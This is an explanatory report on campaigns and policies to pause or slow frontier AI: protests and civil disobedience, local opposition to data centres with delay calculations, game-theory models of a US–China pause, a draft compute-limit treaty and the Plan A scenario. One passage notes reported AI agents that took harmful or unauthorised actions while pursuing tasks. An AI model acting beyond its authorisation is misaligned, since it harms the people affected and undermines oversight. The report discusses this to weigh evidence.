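The halts may still have had some effect. At 14 points a year, a two-week delay amounts to about half a point on the index, too little to distinguish from the normal unevenness of releases. Progress might also have been faster without the halts. But a slowdown large enough to give safety researchers an extra year would be easy to see, and there is no sign of one.

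### Polls, votes and behaviour

Americans are far more hostile to AI in polls than these results suggest. In an NBC survey from early 2026, 46% viewed AI negatively and 26% positively. The polling organisation AP-NORC found in October that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. But in the same poll, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections.

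If 46% of American adults dislike AI, that is around 120 million people. The largest AI safety march in the country up to March 2026 drew about 200 people, or one for every 600,000 of them. Answering a poll takes little effort, and the answer doesn't show whether the respondent cares more about AI than about rent, abortion or immigration. People can also think AI is moving too fast and still use it at work because their colleagues do.

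Votes are a better test, but few Americans have had the chance to vote on AI itself. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, they voted against data centres in many local ballots in November, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. Democrats' victory in Congress is not a mandate to ban superintelligence, since most of their candidates did not campaign on it. Still, politicians seem to expect AI to matter more in future. In September, several possible 2028 presidential candidates hurried to publish plans for regulating it.

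### A coalition with different aims

The groups that dislike AI could agree on a pause more easily than on what should end it. People who fear extinction would restart development when researchers can control a superintelligence. Unions want protection for jobs and pay. Child-safety groups want chatbots that don't encourage teenagers to harm themselves. Someone who objects to AI on principle might never want development to restart.

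They therefore want different laws. Miotti would ban only superintelligence and let companies keep developing other AI for defence and business. A strict law on chatbots for children would barely affect frontier training. Pull the Plug, which helped organise the London march in February, avoids choosing between these aims by asking for citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. If an assembly decided to speed up development, the group's members would have to accept that.

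The groups also doubt each other's claims. Some critics of the industry think talk of extinction is hype to make AI sound powerful, while some AI safety advocates think campaigners exaggerate how much water data centres use. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, went to the London march and found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and too generally hostile to big technology companies.

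Disagreements have also spread to elections. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a campaign fund led by an AI safety advocate supported her opponent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. Sanders has since tried to unite the camps. His proposed moratorium on new data centres appeals to local opponents, and his superintelligence bill appeals to people who fear extinction. Understanding AI argues that such a coalition will probably fail to stop the industry's growth. That prediction may be too pessimistic about particular laws, which can win support from groups that disagree about nearly everything else.

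### The dispute over civil disobedience

Campaigners also disagree about breaking the law, which PauseAI does not allow its members to do. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI but wanted to use direct action, so they set up a separate group, Stop AI. It wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and chained the doors shut. In November 2025, an investigator for the members' public defender walked on stage at a San Francisco event to serve Altman with a subpoena for their trial.

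Stop AI argues that nonviolent resistance works quickly when enough people take part, though the group itself is tiny. Protesters who occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975 could physically prevent its construction, but blocking an AI company's office does not stop a training run in a data centre hundreds of miles away. Blockades of AI companies can therefore work only by getting attention or changing people's minds.

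Many campaigners worry that blockades would reduce support for their cause. AI safety advocates have traditionally tried to persuade companies and officials in private, and they want to be taken seriously. Climate protests provide some evidence against this worry. In a 2024 study in *Nature Sustainability*, Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the British public before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But most of them had known about climate change for decades, so protests for an unfamiliar cause might fare worse.

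Members of Stop AI have also quarrelled over its message. The group once displayed a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All". Matthew Hall, who became its leader in late 2025, thought that too much fear makes people shut down, and began to talk about other harms too. Kirchner, who preferred the original message, walked out of a planning meeting that November. Reichstadter had already left, and by February 2026 he was awaiting trial over protests at OpenAI and acting mostly alone.

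### Do the campaigns exaggerate the danger or help rivals?

On the day the statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, complained that rival laboratories' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta's chief scientist had signed the statement. The conservative site RedState calls fear of AI a replacement for fear of global warming, and regards both as excuses for government control.

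Campaigners can rebut the claim that they made the danger up, because OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have all reported agents that took harmful or unauthorised actions. But those agents were trying to complete tasks, and Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by itself. These incidents fall far short of showing that AI will cause human extinction. Hubinger's 10% is a well-informed person's judgement rather than a measurement, and campaigners who say that AI will kill everyone claim more certainty than he does.

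RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) also suggests that the campaign serves Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who funds ControlAI, led an early investment round in Anthropic and is an observer on its board. RedState repeats a claim that ControlAI drafted the American bill, but the magazine article it quotes says only that the group was consulted. The financial link is real and relevant, but the campaign is an unlikely way to help Anthropic, because the bill would stop the company from training its next model and ControlAI openly opposes the slower pace that Amodei prefers.

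The more general suspicion is that leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. A pause could do this whatever its supporters intend. The Sanders bill would stop the leading companies from advancing, but they could keep selling the frontier models they had already released, and smaller American rivals could not train models to match them.

Bessent and other critics are more worried about foreign rivals, above all China. If American companies paused and Chinese ones did not, the United States could lose its lead without making the world any safer. Sanders, Sobel and "Pacing the Frontier" all accept that one country can't solve the problem alone and propose international agreements.

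## Can local opposition to data centres slow AI?

A company can copy software to another country in minutes, but a data centre needs land, permits, a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. In the United States, towns and counties decide what developers may build on a site, and state agencies issue environmental permits, including air permits for gas turbines. Governors influence the tax breaks that attract developers and often appoint the regulators who oversee grid connections, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

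Opponents can therefore stop a project by persuading just one of these bodies, much as Suffolk County kept the Shoreham reactor closed. They don't need the support of Congress or any AI company. But the developer can usually try another site.

### What the neighbours object to

In September 2025 the planning commission of Howell Township, Michigan, held a meeting about a proposed billion-dollar data centre. More than 100 people spoke against the project, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, according to Understanding AI, which considers fears about water greatly exaggerated.

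National figures support that view. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 17 billion gallons of water for cooling in 2023, roughly 3% of what the country's golf courses use in a year. The power plants that supplied the data centres used about twelve times as much, but the combined total is still less than half of what golf courses use.

The national total doesn't show how data centres affect water supplies in a dry county, though. One measure in Kansas applies to data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons a day, about as much as 330 households. A single site like that could strain a small town's supply, so whether the complaint about water is justified depends on the place.

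The complaint about electricity bills has better support. Berkeley Lab expects data centres to use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030 (Tom's Guide, *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow*, 2026). Household electricity prices have risen more than 10% since 2024, and more than 20% in Ohio. Fuel costs, ageing equipment and work to protect power lines from storms and fires explain part of the rise. How much data centres add depends on local rules. If a utility builds new lines for a data centre and spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay part of it. The Belfer Center describes a Virginia rule that instead makes very large users pay for most of the transmission capacity they reserve, even before they reach full use.

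A data centre's air pollution depends on where its power comes from. About half of the capacity planned for Texas will be at sites that generate some or all of their own electricity, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which can worsen asthma, so neighbours of these sites have reason to be concerned. In Memphis, Black-led groups campaigned against pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility, and Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national opposition to that campaign.

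Noise can be a serious problem for the nearest houses, but most of the evidence is residents' testimony. Opponents are right that data centres provide few jobs once construction ends, although the centres can pay a lot of local tax.

It is harder to say how many opponents dislike AI itself. In a Heatmap poll from August 2026, 75% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). On Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026) reports that support for a nearby data centre fell from 43% to 21% in a year. But these questions don't distinguish people who object to AI from people who would object to any huge building nearby. Most of the common complaints are about local interests, so a different site or a better deal could settle them.

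### Cancelled projects

At least $260 billion of American data centre projects were cancelled between January and September 2026 after sustained local opposition, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Heatmap continuously surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local news. It thinks its total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. About half of the projects that met local opposition during the year were cancelled.

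Other researchers get different totals. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, also counts delays. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that the research firm Relae found only 16 cancellations in the third quarter. Local governments stopped 11 of these, and developers withdrew the other 5.

| Period in 2026 | Who counted | What they counted | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
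| January–March | Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) | At least 75 projects blocked or delayed | About $130 billion |
| April–June | Data Center Watch | 45 projects blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| July–September | Heatmap | Projects cancelled after sustained opposition | About $130 billion |
| July–September | Relae | 16 projects cancelled | $64 billion |

These figures all probably overstate how much computing power opponents have prevented. A project can meet opposition but fail for another reason, such as a lack of customers. Many proposals would never have been built even without opposition. Developers have announced 300 gigawatts of American capacity for 2027–2030, but Rystad Energy expects them to build only 121. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), large users have asked the Texas grid operator for 474 gigawatts, more than five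 times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests are for data centres.

Opposition may even increase the number of proposals, because a developer who needs five sites and expects to lose some will apply for more than five. A town that refuses one of them may therefore block only a backup site.

### Pauses and ballots

In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause when Governor Kathy Hochul stopped state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until officials finish a review, which she expects to take about a year. It doesn't affect applications that were already complete or projects that need only local permits, according to National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*. Maine's legislature passed a pause in April, but the governor vetoed it. At least 21 Maine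 towns and cities had adopted their own limits by November, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026).

Texas matters more, because it has more planned capacity than any other state. In August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until officials had audited their use of power and water. In September he also halted state permits (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The state resumed issuing permits on 17 November, after Abbott lost his bid for re-election, but the hold on grid connections was still in force in early December. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from 19 January.

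Nine states with 41% of planned American data centre capacity now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause on new construction, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). Most of these politicians want the pause to last only until they have written new rules.

On 3 November, voters in 10 states also decided directly on 41 local measures and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B puts the overall vote against data centres at 77% and reports that companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

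Many of the measures are weaker than the headlines suggested. Some are only advisory, some impose pauses as short as 180 days, and several cap a data centre's power, often at 25 megawatts. State law may also protect projects that already have approval. But a 25-megawatt cap rules out any site that could train a frontier model, since the New Carlisle site is about 40 times that size. CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026) explained before the vote that a cap could end a $2 billion Amazon project in Sunbury, Ohio.

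A national halt would stop developers from moving to another state. On 25 March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would stop the construction of new data centres and the expansion of existing ones until Congress passed comprehensive laws on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill has a better chance of passing now that Democrats have won both chambers, but President Trump could veto it.

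### How long a delay would be

Suppose the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor *g* every year, and opponents permanently keep a share *s* of it from being built. To make up for the missing share, the rest has to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), which takes:

delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and opponents remove a fifth of it, the delay is about three months (ln(1.25) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.24 years). If they remove half, the delay is about nine months (ln(2) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.76 years). The delays are short because an industry growing this fast soon replaces the lost capacity.

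The assumed growth rate is about right. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured. At 2.6-fold growth, the two delays fall slightly, to 2.8 and 8.7 months. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant. If capacity only doubled each year, losing half of it would cause a one-year delay.

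The effect also depends on whether developers can rebuild elsewhere and whether refusals keep spreading.

| What opponents achieve | Delay |
|---|---|
| They block a fifth of capacity, and developers rebuild none of it elsewhere | About 3 months |
| They block half, and developers rebuild none of it | About 9 months |
| They block a fifth, and developers rebuild three-quarters of that elsewhere | About 3 weeks |
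| They block more every year, so that capacity doubles annually instead of growing 2.5-fold | About 1 year for a level due in 3 years, and 19 months for one due in 5 |

If local refusals block a fixed share of data centres, they cause a single delay that doesn't grow, however long the refusals last. Refusals that spread are much more effective because they reduce the growth rate, so the delay keeps getting longer.

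The formula assumes that AI's abilities depend on computing power, and that researchers don't compensate for a shortage by finding more efficient methods. It also assumes that frontier developers lose the same share of computing power as everyone else, which is doubtful. The leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so OpenAI or Anthropic could outbid other users for the remaining sites. But losing one very large site could hurt a developer that had planned a training run around it.

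Forecasts of the actual pauses suggest an effect much smaller than a fifth. Rystad Energy expects a new Texas pause that lasts until September 2027 to delay about 3 gigawatts. If the pauses continued for another year, the United States would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177, a loss of 4%. Even if the whole world lost the same share, the formula gives a delay of about two weeks. Only 16% of the capacity that Rystad expects developers to build still needs approval, so opponents can no longer block most of it.

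### Is construction slowing?

Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses satellite images to record when each American data centre's foundations and steel appear. Developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity from July to September, 28% less than in the previous quarter but 55% more than a year earlier. In October they started another 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total on record. They now have 58 gigawatts under construction, nearly as much as the 65 already operating.

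One weak quarter is not good evidence that opposition is working, and the recovery in October doesn't show that it has failed. Data centres open about two years after the decision to build them. Projects that towns refused in 2026 would mostly have opened in 2028 or later, so nobody could yet see the effect on AI's abilities.

Other shortages also slow construction. Developers can wait years for a grid connection. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 also reports shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the step in which manufacturers join processors and memory into a finished unit. Rystad Energy finds that slow construction already delays nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–28 beyond its planned year, far more than the pauses do.

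These delays overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the effect of opposition. If a project can't get a grid connection until 2029, a one-year moratorium in 2027 may not delay it any further. If chips are scarce and a town refuses a data centre, the same chips may just be installed elsewhere. Refusals slow AI more when suitable sites are the main constraint. That could happen if chip factories expand faster than the grid, or if most places with spare power turn developers away.

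The timing of a refusal also affects how much it costs the developer. On Energy estimates that a year's delay costs under $1 million per megawatt before construction, but $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt once the chips have arrived but the site has no power. For a 100-megawatt site, the later delay would cost about $1 billion. A late refusal could therefore do the most financial damage, but projects that far along usually have the strongest legal protection. Developers have also started to sue. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that Hill County, Texas, dropped a one-year ban after a developer sued.

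### Moving away or paying more

Baron Fung, a market analyst quoted by CNA, expects developers who lose a site to move the project rather than abandon it. They can usually find another American county, which is easier than moving abroad.

A national moratorium can push construction into neighbouring countries. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and power, and resumed in 2022. Developers built instead in Johor, in neighbouring Malaysia, which grew from almost nothing into one of the largest data-centre markets in South-East Asia. Singapore's government was managing scarce resources rather than yielding to protesters, but an American moratorium could have a similar result. To prevent this, the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, according to W.Media's *Bernie,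 AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026).

The evidence is clearer that public anger has changed the terms on which developers build. From January, Virginia will require large users to commit to paying for power for 14 years and to put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt as security. Rystad Energy reports that states with more than half of planned capacity already have rules of this kind, and expects the rules to have a more lasting effect than the pauses. Two days after the midterm elections, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds, according to the Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*.

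Such terms will mostly discourage speculators. By Cleanview's figures, building and equipping a data centre costs at least $26 million per megawatt, so Virginia's security deposit is less than 6% of the total. Any company with enough money for the chips can afford that. If the new rules also keep household bills down, they will remove one of the opponents' best arguments against new data centres.

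## Can rival states hold back a technology that each of them wants?

Even a national moratorium on data centres would bind only one country. Bessent's reason for not pausing AI was that China would not pause, and under Dafoe's account of competition, any state that fears a rival would also refuse to pause. But states have sometimes given up weapons that their rivals could also build.

### Guns, bombs and germs

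Tokugawa Japan restricted guns, and people often cite it as a country that gave up a decisive weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, argued that the shoguns who unified the country then let guns almost disappear. Historians of Japan dispute much of this. The shoguns limited who could make and own guns, but lords kept arsenals, and villagers kept guns to protect their crops from wild animals. After 1638 the shoguns had hardly any wars to fight, and no neighbour seriously threatened them for two centuries. They therefore lost little by limiting guns, whereas the United States or China could lose a great deal by limiting AI.

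In March 1946, American officials and scientists proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was already building a bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first. It abstained when a UN commission approved the plan in December, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports two explanations for the plan's failure from later research. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame secrecy, worries about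 sovereignty and American domestic politics.

Individual states have held back more often. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Maas's article for Verfassungsblog counts between 31 and 38 nuclear-weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. South Korea and Taiwan stopped after the United States threatened to withdraw its protection. Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left nearby Angola. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in 1994 in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia invaded it twenty years later, so other governments will probably want firmer guarantees.

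The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made it harder to restart such programmes, but it let five states keep their bombs. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers agreed to it only when each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapon from everyone else. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for stopping third countries than for stopping the two leading states.

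States can secretly break a ban that nobody verifies, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The American military lost little when President Nixon gave them up in 1969, because germs act slowly, can infect the attacker's own side and added nothing essential to a nuclear arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, hiding much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected in 1989.

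States gave up these weapons most readily when they doubted the weapons' usefulness or could rely on something else, such as an ally's protection. AI is a hard case by that standard because it is useful in almost every industry as well as in war, and no stronger power could protect the United States or China if either fell behind. An AI treaty would therefore depend heavily on detecting violations, which the treaty on biological weapons failed to do.

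Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an international agency for AI, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, stress how different the two technologies are. AI is mostly software, private companies develop it, and nothing like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that it is dangerous. The closest match to uranium is the specialised chip, since few factories can make one. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and a thief can copy a finished model, which nobody can do with a bomb. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful for describing rivalry precisely, learning from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and getting people to take ambitious proposals seriously. The comparison can serve these purposes even though AI differs from a bomb, but it doesn't show how likely an AI treaty is to work.

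### When would a pause serve both sides?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the problem as a game between two states. Each either races to build superintelligence or pauses to make it as safe as possible. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but anyone can check their mathematics. It uses these terms:

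- *s* is the chance that a state's superintelligence will be safe if that state wins. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.
- *C* is the cost of losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Both states suffer this cost, whichever of them caused it.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. A state that loses the race safely gets 1 − *W*, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing.
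- *P* is a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. It is one half for equals and higher for a state with a lead.
- σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a lead helps.
- *B* is (1 − *s*) ÷ σ, which measures how much speed a state gains by racing while its rival pauses.

If its rival is pausing, a state does better to pause when:

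*C* ≥ [*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

If its rival is racing, it does better to pause only when:

*C* ≥ [*sW* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

Suppose the two states are equal, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. *B* is then 1.5, and the two thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. If both governments think that losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good, *C* is 3, and each state can expect these results:

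| | Its rival pauses | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| It races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. If the rival pauses, pausing has a payoff of 0.50 and racing 0.33. If the rival races, racing has a payoff of −0.03 and pausing −0.19. Both states would prefer a mutual pause, but whether they get it depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. If *C* were below 1.59, each would race whatever the other did, and if it were above 8.86, each would pause.

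A large lead makes agreement harder. Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. With *C* still at 3, the leader should pause even if its rival races. But the rival should race, because its threshold has risen to 3.56 and racing is its only real chance of winning.

The thresholds also depend on how dangerous governments think racing is. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried a 5% risk, equal states would need a *C* of at least 2.93 to support a mutual pause. The model's assumptions also favor pausing. In the model, a pause removes all the danger, and one of the two states still gets superintelligence afterwards. A government that expected a pause to remove only half the danger would have less reason to agree to one.

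Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite open letters, polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several countries have founded. This is good evidence of concern, but it isn't evidence that any government is worried enough to stop developing AI. Their model also leaves out inspections and secret cheating.

### How long could an agreement last?

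In the main example in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leading country and a follower six months behind both agree to stop improving their AI. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the follower cheated, it would slow down as it got closer, because there would be less left to learn, and it would need 12 months to catch up. The leader would therefore have 12 months to notice and restart its own programme.

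The time the follower would need to catch up through a secret project shrinks even while both countries obey the pause, because they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a project that began later would go faster. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it began after both countries had obeyed for a year, and in 5.7 months if it began after two years.

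1. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both obey, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race.
2. A cheat who is caught in time also gets 1.0, because the other country restarts. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.
3. The less time inspectors have, the harder they must look to reach 32%. If they have *w* months, they need to be able to find violations at a rate of 0.383 ÷ *w* a month.
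4. Inspection costs each country 27 times that rate. A country gains only 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, so it will pay for a rate of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 a month.
5. At that rate inspectors need at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months, and from then on inspection costs more than the agreement is worth.

The agreement could last 31.8 months if inspection cost half as much, but it could never start if inspection cost twice as much. A verified promise to do equal amounts of safety research would extend the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides.

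Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. A 32% chance of getting caught might deter a government that calculates this way, but one that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping detection. The result also assumes a temporary lead would be decisive. In the example, a follower who cheated from the start would overtake the leader for a while, but the leader would still be first to build AI that outperforms top experts at everything.

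The general point about chips is more reliable than the dates. If an agreement freezes what AI can do but lets computing power grow, a country could cheat faster every month, leaving the others less time to respond. If the countries also stopped adding chips, they would avoid this loss of time.

### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted most of what such a treaty would need. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries, and each could veto the decisions of its technical staff. The rules for training a new model would depend on how many computing operations it took:

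| Computing operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The treaty's ban would start at a tenth of the threshold in Sanders's bill. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in 2025, took about three times as many operations to train as the treaty would permit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

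To enforce these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. Governments would update their lists of these chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group small enough to escape inspection would be too slow for a banned training run. Investigators would look for undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers.

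This limit would soon be too high if research on algorithms continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. To keep the same degree of control, inspectors would have to reduce the largest unmonitored group at the same rate:

largest unmonitored group after *t* years = 16 ÷ 3^*t* chips

The limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers. This may be impossible, and Scher and colleagues consider it wrong. They therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to interview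 them regularly.

Much of the rest has been done before. American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits under the START I nuclear arms treaty, and countries have declared 97 chemical weapons factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped warships. They don't mention that Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, or that a new naval race followed.

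### A delay until 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends letting AI advance much further before stopping. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the scenario, the two governments would take joint control of new chips and trace 98.5% of existing ones. Companies would keep training better models under a limit that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI matched the most brilliant people, and use millions of these systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

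| | Scher and colleagues' treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI stops | Near its level in 2025 | At the level of top human experts |
| Research on general AI | Banned | Allowed but made public |
| How long | Until it is safe, perhaps decades | Until about 2040 |
| Last resort against cheats | Disrupting their AI projects, possibly by force | Destroying their data centres |

Plan A has a deadline partly because arms treaties tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. The scenario's forecasters also calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, and the agreement should have served its purpose by then.

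Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan could make a collapse of the agreement much worse. Under the plan, computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power would make AI improve itself about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2040, a change that would otherwise take a year might therefore take less than a day.

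Plan A tries to prevent this by putting American data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones in Canada, where the United States could. Forethought doubts that either country would destroy the other's data centres. Under nuclear deterrence, a government does not attack because its enemy would retaliate. Under Plan A, a government would have to attack even though it expected to lose its own data centres in return, and it could keep them by joining the race instead. Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips and improving software slowly.

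That fits the lesson of Gan's model, although Gan's 18.9 months and Plan A's five-year pause are not directly comparable. From 2034, computing power in Plan A would take at least a year to double, instead of six months, so the time to respond would shrink more slowly.

The two plans also treat the leading country differently from Baruch's. He asked the Soviet Union to accept controls while the United States kept its bombs. Plan A would let China nearly catch up. Astral Codex Ten thinks this would help persuade Beijing, but Forethought fears it could leave China dominant if the agreement failed. American leaders may therefore be harder to convince. In Axios' *First look*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, said he still wanted to recommend what would be good even if "your audience is probably not going to listen".

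### Why restraint gets harder with time

Governments that aren't ready to stop AI might still want the option to stop it later. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks what could take that option away. He also worked on the draft treaty, and is not the Barnett who helps run Mechanize.

Control is easiest at the start of the chip supply chain. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, can make them. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits. Most AI computing power is also in a fairly small number of large data centres. But chips that have been dispersed or hidden would be difficult to recover. Smugglers and ordinary buyers are spreading them more widely, and some governments may hide them in military sites or stockpile them if they expect a treaty.

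Other changes would be almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm, and by some estimates, better algorithms cut the computing power needed sixtyfold each year, rather than threefold. At that rate, the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip in about eight months to remain as strict. Companies are also learning to train a model across many separate sites, which could let a cheat use many groups of chips, each too small for inspection.

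An agreement would be hardest to verify if someone had already built a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The model might take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and no one knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people used even small groups of chips. If AI systems could also do AI research unaided, interviewing human researchers would no longer reveal much.

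Barnett recommends steps that would not slow AI now: tracking chips, requiring new ones to report their location, renting out computing power instead of selling chips to small buyers, and making companies disclose what their models can do. The United States and China could also start exchanging information about their data centres. Most of this would be cheap compared with a pause and would help prevent ordinary smuggling and misuse.

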